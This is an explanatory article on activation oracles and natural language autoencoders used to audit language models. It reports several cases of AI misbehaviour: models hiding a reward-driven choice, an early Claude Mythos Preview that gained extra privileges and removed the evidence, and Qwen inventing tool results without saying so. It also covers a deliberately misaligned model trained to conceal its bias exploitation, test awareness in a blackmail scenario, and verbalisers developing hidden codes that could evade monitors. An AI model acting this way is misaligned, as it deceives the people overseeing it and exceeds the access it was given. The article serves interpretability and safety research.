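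- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive;
- ordinary text, where the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

The third kind needs no labels because the text contains the answer. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

To insert an activation *v* into the oracle, *v* is scaled to the same length as the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder token, then added to *h*. If *h* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* = (0, 20), the scaled *v* is (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). The scaling keeps activations from different layers at a comparable strength.

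One test used models that other researchers had trained to play the game Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal activations. On another task, finding an instruction the model had received in encoded form, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks, even when the alternatives included methods that only question the model. The oracles' training had not included activations from specially trained copies of a model.

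An oracle can also answer correctly for the wrong reason, by reconstructing the text around the activation and answering from that text, as any language model could (*text inversion*). To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food and similar details. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35%. The answers were not in the prompt, so at least some of them came from the activations. But most answers were wrong, and the oracles had not been trained to express doubt.

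The training questions may be partly at fault. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that many of the answers in Pan and colleagues' dataset are hard to find in the activations, so training on it rewards guessing and vague answers. To make new questions, they have a language model split the target model's step-by-step reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from its activations. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding other changes, such as reading several layers, raised it to 0.435.

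### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether a second model can recover the activation from it. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target model:

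- The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one token. It writes four or five short pieces of text.
- The *reconstructor* reads only this text. It keeps the target model's layers up to the one under study, takes the activation at the end of its own prompt, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. The result is its estimate of the original activation.

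Training begins with a *warm start*, because untrained copies produce nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. One passage, from a history of Korea, broke off inside the name of a book, and its summary mentioned the formal style, the political events and the need to complete the name. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude saw only the text, so at this stage the summaries are guesses about what the activations encode.

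In the second stage, the two parts train together without summaries. The loss is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression.

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, because its output is a sequence of separate words, which does not change smoothly with the verbaliser's weights. The reward is −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². In the open-model version, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training compares their rewards. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, training makes the last one more likely and the first one less likely.

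A second term in the verbaliser's training, the *KL penalty*, discourages it from drifting from the style it learned in the warm start. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the penalty compares the verbaliser's current next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. If *p* is a token's current probability and *q* is its earlier one, the penalty is proportional to the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all tokens.

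Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the verbaliser now gives the first a probability of 0.9. If the earlier probability was 0.5, the sum is 0.9 log(1.8) + 0.1 log(0.2), or about 0.37. If it was 0.001, the sum is about 5.9. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the verbaliser shifts probability among sensible words, but large when it switches to a word that it would almost never have used before.

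The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the variance is 0.5. If the reconstructions are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), the loss is 0.125 and the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. Each reconstruction is only halfway from the mean to the true activation, even though the FVE is 0.75.

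The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Each doubling of the number of training steps increased FVE by about the same amount. A higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more useful text. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller models but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information known to be relevant.

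### Why the text stays readable

A private code would get just as high a reconstruction reward as good English if the reconstructor could decode it. The verbaliser could also get a high reward by copying the input text, because the reconstructor could recompute the activation from that text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the warm start is the main reason the verbaliser doesn't develop a code. Some early runs without it produced garbled text even as their FVE rose. The KL penalty then discourages the verbaliser from abandoning the style of the summaries. The descriptions are under 500 tokens and many inputs are longer, so the verbaliser can't copy those inputs in full, though it sometimes copies single sentences.

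To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. However, the writing got steadily worse during training, and the verbaliser might still develop a code if trained for long enough.

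An NLA may *confabulate*, producing readable but false text, for example by quoting a sentence that was never in the input. Šekrst and Geld add that a description may contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings using other methods.

### Changing behaviour by editing a description

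The reconstructor turns text into activations, which allows a direct test of whether a description is connected to what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme.

They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then reconstructed one activation from the original description and one from the edited description, and subtracted the first from the second. They added the difference, a direction from rabbit to mouse, to the model's real activation at the line break. The edit succeeded roughly half the time. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared as a rhyme and the model mostly ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but some lines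 were garbled.

The experiment shows that the direction can affect the rhyme, but not that the model had planned it. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction might just have made that word more likely. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement did change it consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

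In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. NLA descriptions did mention it, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions at a single token of the code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction, and all its answers were numbers. The edit didn't tell the model to choose odd numbers, so its choice apparently depended on the information about the reward.

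Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld favour a weaker reading, in which the model may respond to the direction just as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The steering would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it represents a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

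### Tracing a fault to the training data

In a more practical case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied in it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Across five conversations, each with a different language, descriptions repeatedly named the language the model would later use and almost never named other foreign languages.

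This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from weak cues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is good evidence that the NLA had pointed to a real fault, though it does not prove that every detail in the descriptions was right. The fault would have been hard to find by asking questions, since nobody had a reason to ask whether an English-speaking user was Russian.

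In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the calculator. An attribution graph, a slower method that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, supported this account.

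### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them as tests and behaves differently. Researchers can notice this recognition when it appears in the model's output, but it may be present only in the activations. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's reasoning contained no such suspicion.

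Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this more systematically. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation, generated a description for each token, and had a language model decide whether the description referred to a test. They counted the conversation as "aware" if at least one description did. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers 97% of the time on 186 descriptions.

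For comparison, the same procedure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations with the model (4%), both about designing tests. Awareness measured this way exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's output contained no mention of being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% on real conversations with Claude.

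The 5% line is a rough guide. Each conversation has 50 descriptions, so if the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of conversations. Sampling tokens at random can also miss the evidence. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant part of a long reply.

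Two further experiments changed how strongly the model should represent a situation as a test. Steering the activations towards "this is a test" raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory, lowered the measure or left it unchanged on each of the eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

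These results make it likely that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this might be the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark, either of which would change in the same way in all these experiments. The measure is also only relative, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model represents 20% of the conversations as tests.

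### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

The auditing experiment tested whether NLAs help with a complete investigation. The target model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the target model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide why it did so.

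An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it explained in its report that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Without access to the target's training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

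Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected these habits. The researchers had trained both the sparse autoencoder and the NLA on general text that did not include the invented study. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, so this result is evidence only about sparse autoencoders trained on general text.

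The NLA also had an advantage because the researchers made it from the misaligned model itself, as they would in a real audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. When a description named the study, that information may have come partly from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation. This matters less to an auditor who only needs a lead, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that the NLA reads activations accurately. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading scheme to give more credit to evidence from inside the model.

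NLAs did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. They also did not help when the agent could search only the early training data, because it found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

### Which layer and which tokens to read

A standard NLA reads a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. Bauer and colleagues found that an activation oracle reading one layer did best at a depth of 62%. But the best layer depends on the information being sought. In the audit, descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the target model referred to reward-model bias, while those from an NLA trained two thirds of the way through referred only to particular habits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested an NLA trained on layer 24 on six Taboo models.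 It revealed the secret word more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. Newer NLAs can read several layers at once.

Compute limits how many activations a user can translate into text. The NLAs released for open models write about 130 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 1.3 million tokens. Anthropic's own NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of conversations much longer than 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. Raising the FVE of an NLA for Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

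Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which tokens are worth reading. The threats they studied were instructions that an attacker had hidden in a text and models that lied or concealed a word. On three of their four datasets, only 1.3% to 30% of descriptions mentioned the threat. In the dataset that marked the hidden instructions, descriptions of tokens inside them mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of other tokens.

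A simple model using only a token's position and its place in the conversation, such as the user's message or the markers before the reply, usually selected better tokens to describe than 13 measures of the target model's computation did. On three of the datasets, describing only the 5% of tokens it ranked highest achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing every token. For the 10,000-token conversation, this would reduce the number of generated tokens from 1.3 million to 65,000. However, the threat in each dataset appears in a fixed part of the conversation, which makes position unusually informative. An attacker who knew the rule could hide an instruction elsewhere.

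Another way to save money is to average the activations of neighbouring tokens and describe the average once. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helps when the information is spread over a passage. When a model had invented a fact, averaging over more tokens revealed the invention more often, until the average included tokens outside the invented passage. But Taboo words appear mainly at the start of a reply, and averaging made them harder to find.

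### When to ask a question

An activation oracle is convenient if the user knows what to ask. It can give a short answer about one property, while an NLA may describe the text's format and topic but leave out that property. Oracles also take less compute to train.

The wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. If a user asks whether the model represents someone as Russian, an oracle can answer "yes" because the question makes it plausible. An unprompted mention of Russian by an NLA is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that confabulated answers were harder to recognise because they fitted the question.

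Two methods can reduce this problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle "evaluation or deployment?" in both orders and averaging the results, since a model may favour whichever option comes last. Bauer and colleagues recommend comparing the oracle's scores for "yes" and "no" instead of taking its answer. On a test for flattery, the original oracle from Karvonen and colleagues was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no", but its scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83.

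They also recommend asking the same question several times. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Supplying more activations also helps. On questions about why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, the average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with activations from the last token to 2.10 with those from the last 50.

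A linear probe is still the better choice for a narrow property with labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on several such tasks and could not get them to beat probes consistently. They think oracles are more useful for open questions, especially when the model's written reasoning doesn't contain the answer.

### Describing the difference between two models

Companies often retrain an existing model for a new purpose, and an auditor may want to know what the retraining changed. The auditor can give both models the same prompt, subtract the original model's activation from the new model's, and describe the difference in words. The subtraction removes the part that encodes the prompt and leaves the part that changed. For example, if the new model's activation is (2, 1, 0.5) and the original's is (2, 1, 0), the difference is (0, 0, 0.5).

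An NLA is trained only on whole activations from one model, so it might not work on activations from a different model or on the difference between two activations. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested both cases in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the NLAs released for four open models.

NLAs mostly still worked on lightly retrained models. The FVE stayed about the same or rose slightly for retrained versions of three of the four original models, but it fell by an average of 0.31 for Taboo versions of Llama 3.3 70B on prompts about the secret word. The NLA became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had been heavily retrained for programming.

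Torrielli and colleagues provide good evidence that an NLA does more than reconstruct the prompt when it reads such models. They gave the same text to Taboo models with different secret words. The model's own word appeared in the descriptions for 12% to 25% of tokens, and another model's word for no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

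Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested arithmetic on activations with about 30,000 analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the description of the result contained "queen". At the best token position, the descriptions contained the correct word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted one. Some answers might have come from one word alone, since a description of "Baghdad" may mention Iraq. The success rate was still 77% to 82% among analogies where descriptions of the third word ("woman" in the example) never mentioned the answer.

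They then described the differences between Taboo models and their originals. For most of the secret words, the NLA's descriptions included the word for at least some tokens, and the most informative tokens were often in the system prompt and the markers around it. These tokens come before the user's message, so their activations are the same whatever the user asks, and the auditor doesn't need a clever question or a reply. But "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" also appeared in descriptions of models with other secrets. An auditor should therefore compare descriptions across several retrained models before concluding that such a word is the secret.

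The last comparison used versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained on harmful advice. An auditing agent received the output of one method and tried to work out what the training had changed. The table gives its average grade from 1 to 5. The Activation Difference Lens combines patching with steering and needs no training, while the agent in the last column could only question the two models:

| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
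|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The NLA beat questions alone but did worse on average than the other two methods. Its descriptions tended to open with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and to mention financial advice only in passing. The agent took the format to be the main finding. The warm start may be partly responsible, since its summaries describe style and genre.

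Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained two of the NLAs further on differences, with an extra reward for naming the right word. On seven Taboo models kept out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and words that the NLA had almost never named before remained hidden.

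## Checking what the generated text says

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can earn a high reward for a false description. Suppose a layer produces only two activations, (1, 0) for passages about Korean history and (0, 1) for passages about French cooking. The verbaliser describes the first as "a passage about King Sejong", and the reconstructor learns to return (1, 0) whenever the description contains his name, so the reconstruction is perfect even for passages that never mention him.

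Šekrst and Geld therefore argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text *identifies* an activation. They compare reconstruction with a stricter test, in which researchers change the network and see whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. In one 2025 experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test, but the NLA's training would not penalise the mistake about King Sejong.

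The stricter test takes a lot of human work for every prompt. It also isn't fully independent of the explanation, because the features come from a second model trained to imitate the original. The answer "Sacramento", however, came from the original model.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner on whether the reward favours sensible claims. One NLA had the usual warm start, and the other's warm start taught it to make implausible claims. They finished training with FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68, so the second verbaliser would have gained almost no extra reward by making more plausible claims.

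### Testing one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims about the input and compare each with the text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

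They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy. They consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

Repetition was a more practical guide to accuracy. When descriptions were generated for the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. But a verbaliser's own biases can also cause repetition. For example, the word "book" appeared in descriptions of Taboo models that had other secret words.

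In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed claims instead of deleting them. If swapping one detail for another makes the reconstruction clearly worse, the reconstruction depended on that detail. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the NLA released for Qwen2.5 7B. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because a related test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

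Many of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto's probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. The warm start may then make the verbaliser more likely to invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude to be specific and to include examples from the text, which Claude could see. The verbaliser learned to write the same way from the activation alone.

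### Codes that survive translation

As the previous section described, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the loss from these changes did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes hidden in punctuation or word order, but a code can also consist of false statements. If the verbaliser always writes "copper" when the activation encodes "silver", the reconstructor can learn the convention, and a French translation would preserve it.

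Dingeto found codes of this kind in artificial stories whose content was known exactly, and they appeared in all five runs of standard training. To expose them, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the verbaliser's output. Where the descriptions contained codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to affect it. Nobody has shown that the released NLAs use such codes, and Dingeto attributes the Qwen results to missing details instead.

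### Useful descriptions with unsupported claims

A description can contain many false claims and still be informative. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the two separately, using a language model as the judge in three roles:

- The *utility* judge sees only the description and answers questions about the text or about what the target model does next.
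- The *source-support* judge sees the description and the text up to the activation. It splits the description into claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The *writing* judge sees only the description and counts defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition.

The table gives their results for the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. The questions about the text covered features such as topic, sentiment and tense. For behaviour, the judge predicted whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and the score is an average F1, where 100 is perfect.

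| Target model | Questions about the text | Picking the real continuation from ten | Behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 82.7 | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.4 | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 84.1 | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 65.1 | 76.4% |

One of their examples shows how both results are possible. The text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's description gave three wrong names, including "Kristopher Ellis", but a reader could still tell from the description that the text was giving somebody's real name.

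An "unsupported" claim can still be true. In the rhyming example, the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line. That word had not yet appeared in the text, so the claim would apparently count as unsupported under Lek and colleagues' definition, even if the model was planning the rhyme. The figures in the last column may therefore overstate how much of the generated text is wrong, though this does not explain the invented names.

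Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B to see how the descriptions changed during training. To check that each description conveyed more than the topic, they compared it with the description of a very similar text for which the same question had a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" require different answers to "Who lent the book?" At the start, the judge typically assigned the right answer about two to three times as much probability when given the matching description as when given the other one. After a few hundred training steps, the ratio was between three and eleven.

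The share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects also rose. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or the judge. Further training did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

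### What the reward cannot distinguish

The usual reward also gives no credit for some kinds of true information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out two of them, but the reconstructor has to return a single guess. If it guesses (1, 0) after reading "horizontal", the squared error is 0 when the activation is right and 4 when it is left, which averages 2. With no description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbaliser gains no reward by writing "horizontal".

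NLAs scale every activation and every guess to length 1, so the squared error is 2 − 2(*h* · *u*), where *h* is the activation and *u* is the guess. The lowest possible average error is therefore 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where *μ* is the mean of the activations that fit the description. For "horizontal", the mean is (0, 0) and the error is 2. The description "right or up" also leaves two candidates, but their mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the error is about 0.59. The reward depends on where the remaining candidates lie as well as on how many the description rules out.

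In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and removes the noise. The verbaliser is rewarded if its description helps the reconstructor do this.

With this change, the true activation in the example, (1, 0), is shrunk to (0.8, 0), and random noise, invented here for illustration, moves it to (0.5, 0.5). That point is equally close to the shrunken versions of "right" and "up". Without a description, the best estimate lies between them at about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The description "horizontal" rules out "up", so the best estimate moves to about (0.80, 0) and the error falls to 0.04. Training the verbaliser to reduce this error would now favour writing "horizontal".

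On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of standard training's improvement in utility, with a smaller increase in confabulation and fewer writing defects. The four-directions argument explains why the new reward can favour more informative text, but not why that text should contain fewer false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording because it never compares the description with the source. Slower growth in confabulation is also a modest gain when most claims are unsupported to begin with.

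### Claims about the model's reasoning

All these error rates are for claims about the input, but auditors usually care more about claims about the model. Bazzani and Mossing recount how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. According to the NLA descriptions, the clean-up was an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor can confirm from the transcript that the model removed the evidence, but not that it did so to avoid detection.

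A claim about a purpose is more like a theme than a quotation, and themes are more reliable, so we can't conclude that three quarters of such claims are false. The purpose may also be present in the activation when an exact name isn't. However, the warm start trained the verbaliser on Claude's guesses, which taught it to write plausible accounts of thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that it could infer more than the activation contains. If an activation encoded only "deleting logs after an exploit", a language model could easily add "to avoid detection", just as a human reader would.

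Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on questions whose answers depend on the model as well as the text. The first test looked for *latent knowledge*, meaning information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions must have contained some true information that Qwen could not extract from the text when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not have needed the NLA.

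The second test was about the cause of a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading mark and asked again. A changed answer meant that the mark had influenced Qwen. A judge then tried to tell from an NLA description whether this had happened. This is closer to testing a claim about reasoning, because the judge's verdict is checked against the model's behaviour rather than the wording of the text. Scores improved early in training, but neither further training nor improvements to the NLA raised them much after that.

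In the third test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Descriptions of the invented passages sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". This could mean that Qwen represented the records as invented, or only that they looked like test data. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

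CHIVE, a 2026 evaluation by Karvonen and colleagues, tested whether such tools help people or models predict how a target model would respond to a changed prompt. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several methods that read activations, including NLAs, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would do in other circumstances.

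The CHIVE result also affects how to read Lek and colleagues' behaviour scores. Their judge never saw the transcript, so a score of 84 shows that the description contains information about behaviour, but not that it adds anything beyond the transcript. An NLA might still help with other tasks, such as the audit of the misaligned Haiku model, where agents had to explain habits they could already observe.

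### Training for more truthful descriptions

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 500 steps in the usual way, then for another 50 with a judge that rewarded claims the text supported and penalised claims it contradicted. The descriptions became much more accurate. The main drawback was that the NLAs became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations by steering.

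Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, since a verbaliser can avoid false claims by claiming very little. The judge can also check only what is in the text, so the extra training may make a description more accurate about names and quotations but not about motives. A reader might then trust its claims about motives more.

Continuing the ordinary training isn't a reliable remedy either. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every test score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing Taboo words and steered concepts, but they got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the technique used to answer a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising. The verbaliser may have replaced this information with details that were more useful to the reconstructor. Because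 FVE won't reveal the decline, deciding when to stop training requires tests that resemble the intended use.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that mattered to the reconstruction. The reward went up, but individual claims did no better on a separate check. The verbaliser had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward.

In July 2026, Dingeto proposed training the target model instead, so that chosen information is easy to read from its activations. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to one layer during training. The model and the classifiers together minimise

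language-modelling loss + *w* × classifier loss,

where *w* sets how much the classifiers matter. Dingeto then discards these classifiers and fits new probes, since the model might have adapted to the original ones.

On the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on RECAP models described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were less complete on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. New probes detected whether a word was present in the text with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. RECAP made the model's predictions slightly worse, equivalent to giving the correct next token about 1% less probability. A new verbaliser was right about the chosen content only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with nearly 0% without RECAP.

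The probes were more useful than the verbaliser for checking for false claims. Dingeto edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, and these edits removed about 87% of the penalty for false claims. Probes on the RECAP model still separated the false claims from true ones with an AUC of 0.95, but on the ordinary model they did no better than chance.

RECAP requires someone to choose the content in advance, so it lacks one of the main advantages of an NLA. It also needs correct labels, which are easy to get for words in a text but not for intentions. Only the developer can use it, because it changes how the model is trained.

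### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Despite these problems, Anthropic wants to make more use of methods that read activations. Its interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now puts more effort into research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

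Models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only a model's output may therefore miss more, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

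Such monitors are worth deploying even if they are unreliable, as long as people treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve a serious problem, and a monitor flags 60 of those and 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,060 conversations, and about one in 18 of them has the problem. Reviewing 1,060 conversations is far easier than reviewing a million, but the monitor misses 40 problem conversations, so other safeguards are still necessary.

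### A checking routine

The following steps use an invented example in which an NLA description of a coding assistant's activation includes the phrase "concealing the failed test from the user".

1. **Read more than one description.** Generate several for the same token and for its neighbours. A single mention of concealment is weak evidence, but repeated mentions in different words are worth following up.
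2. **Check whatever the transcript can settle.** Find out whether a test failed and whether the assistant left it out of its report. If no test failed, the claim has probably come from the verbaliser.
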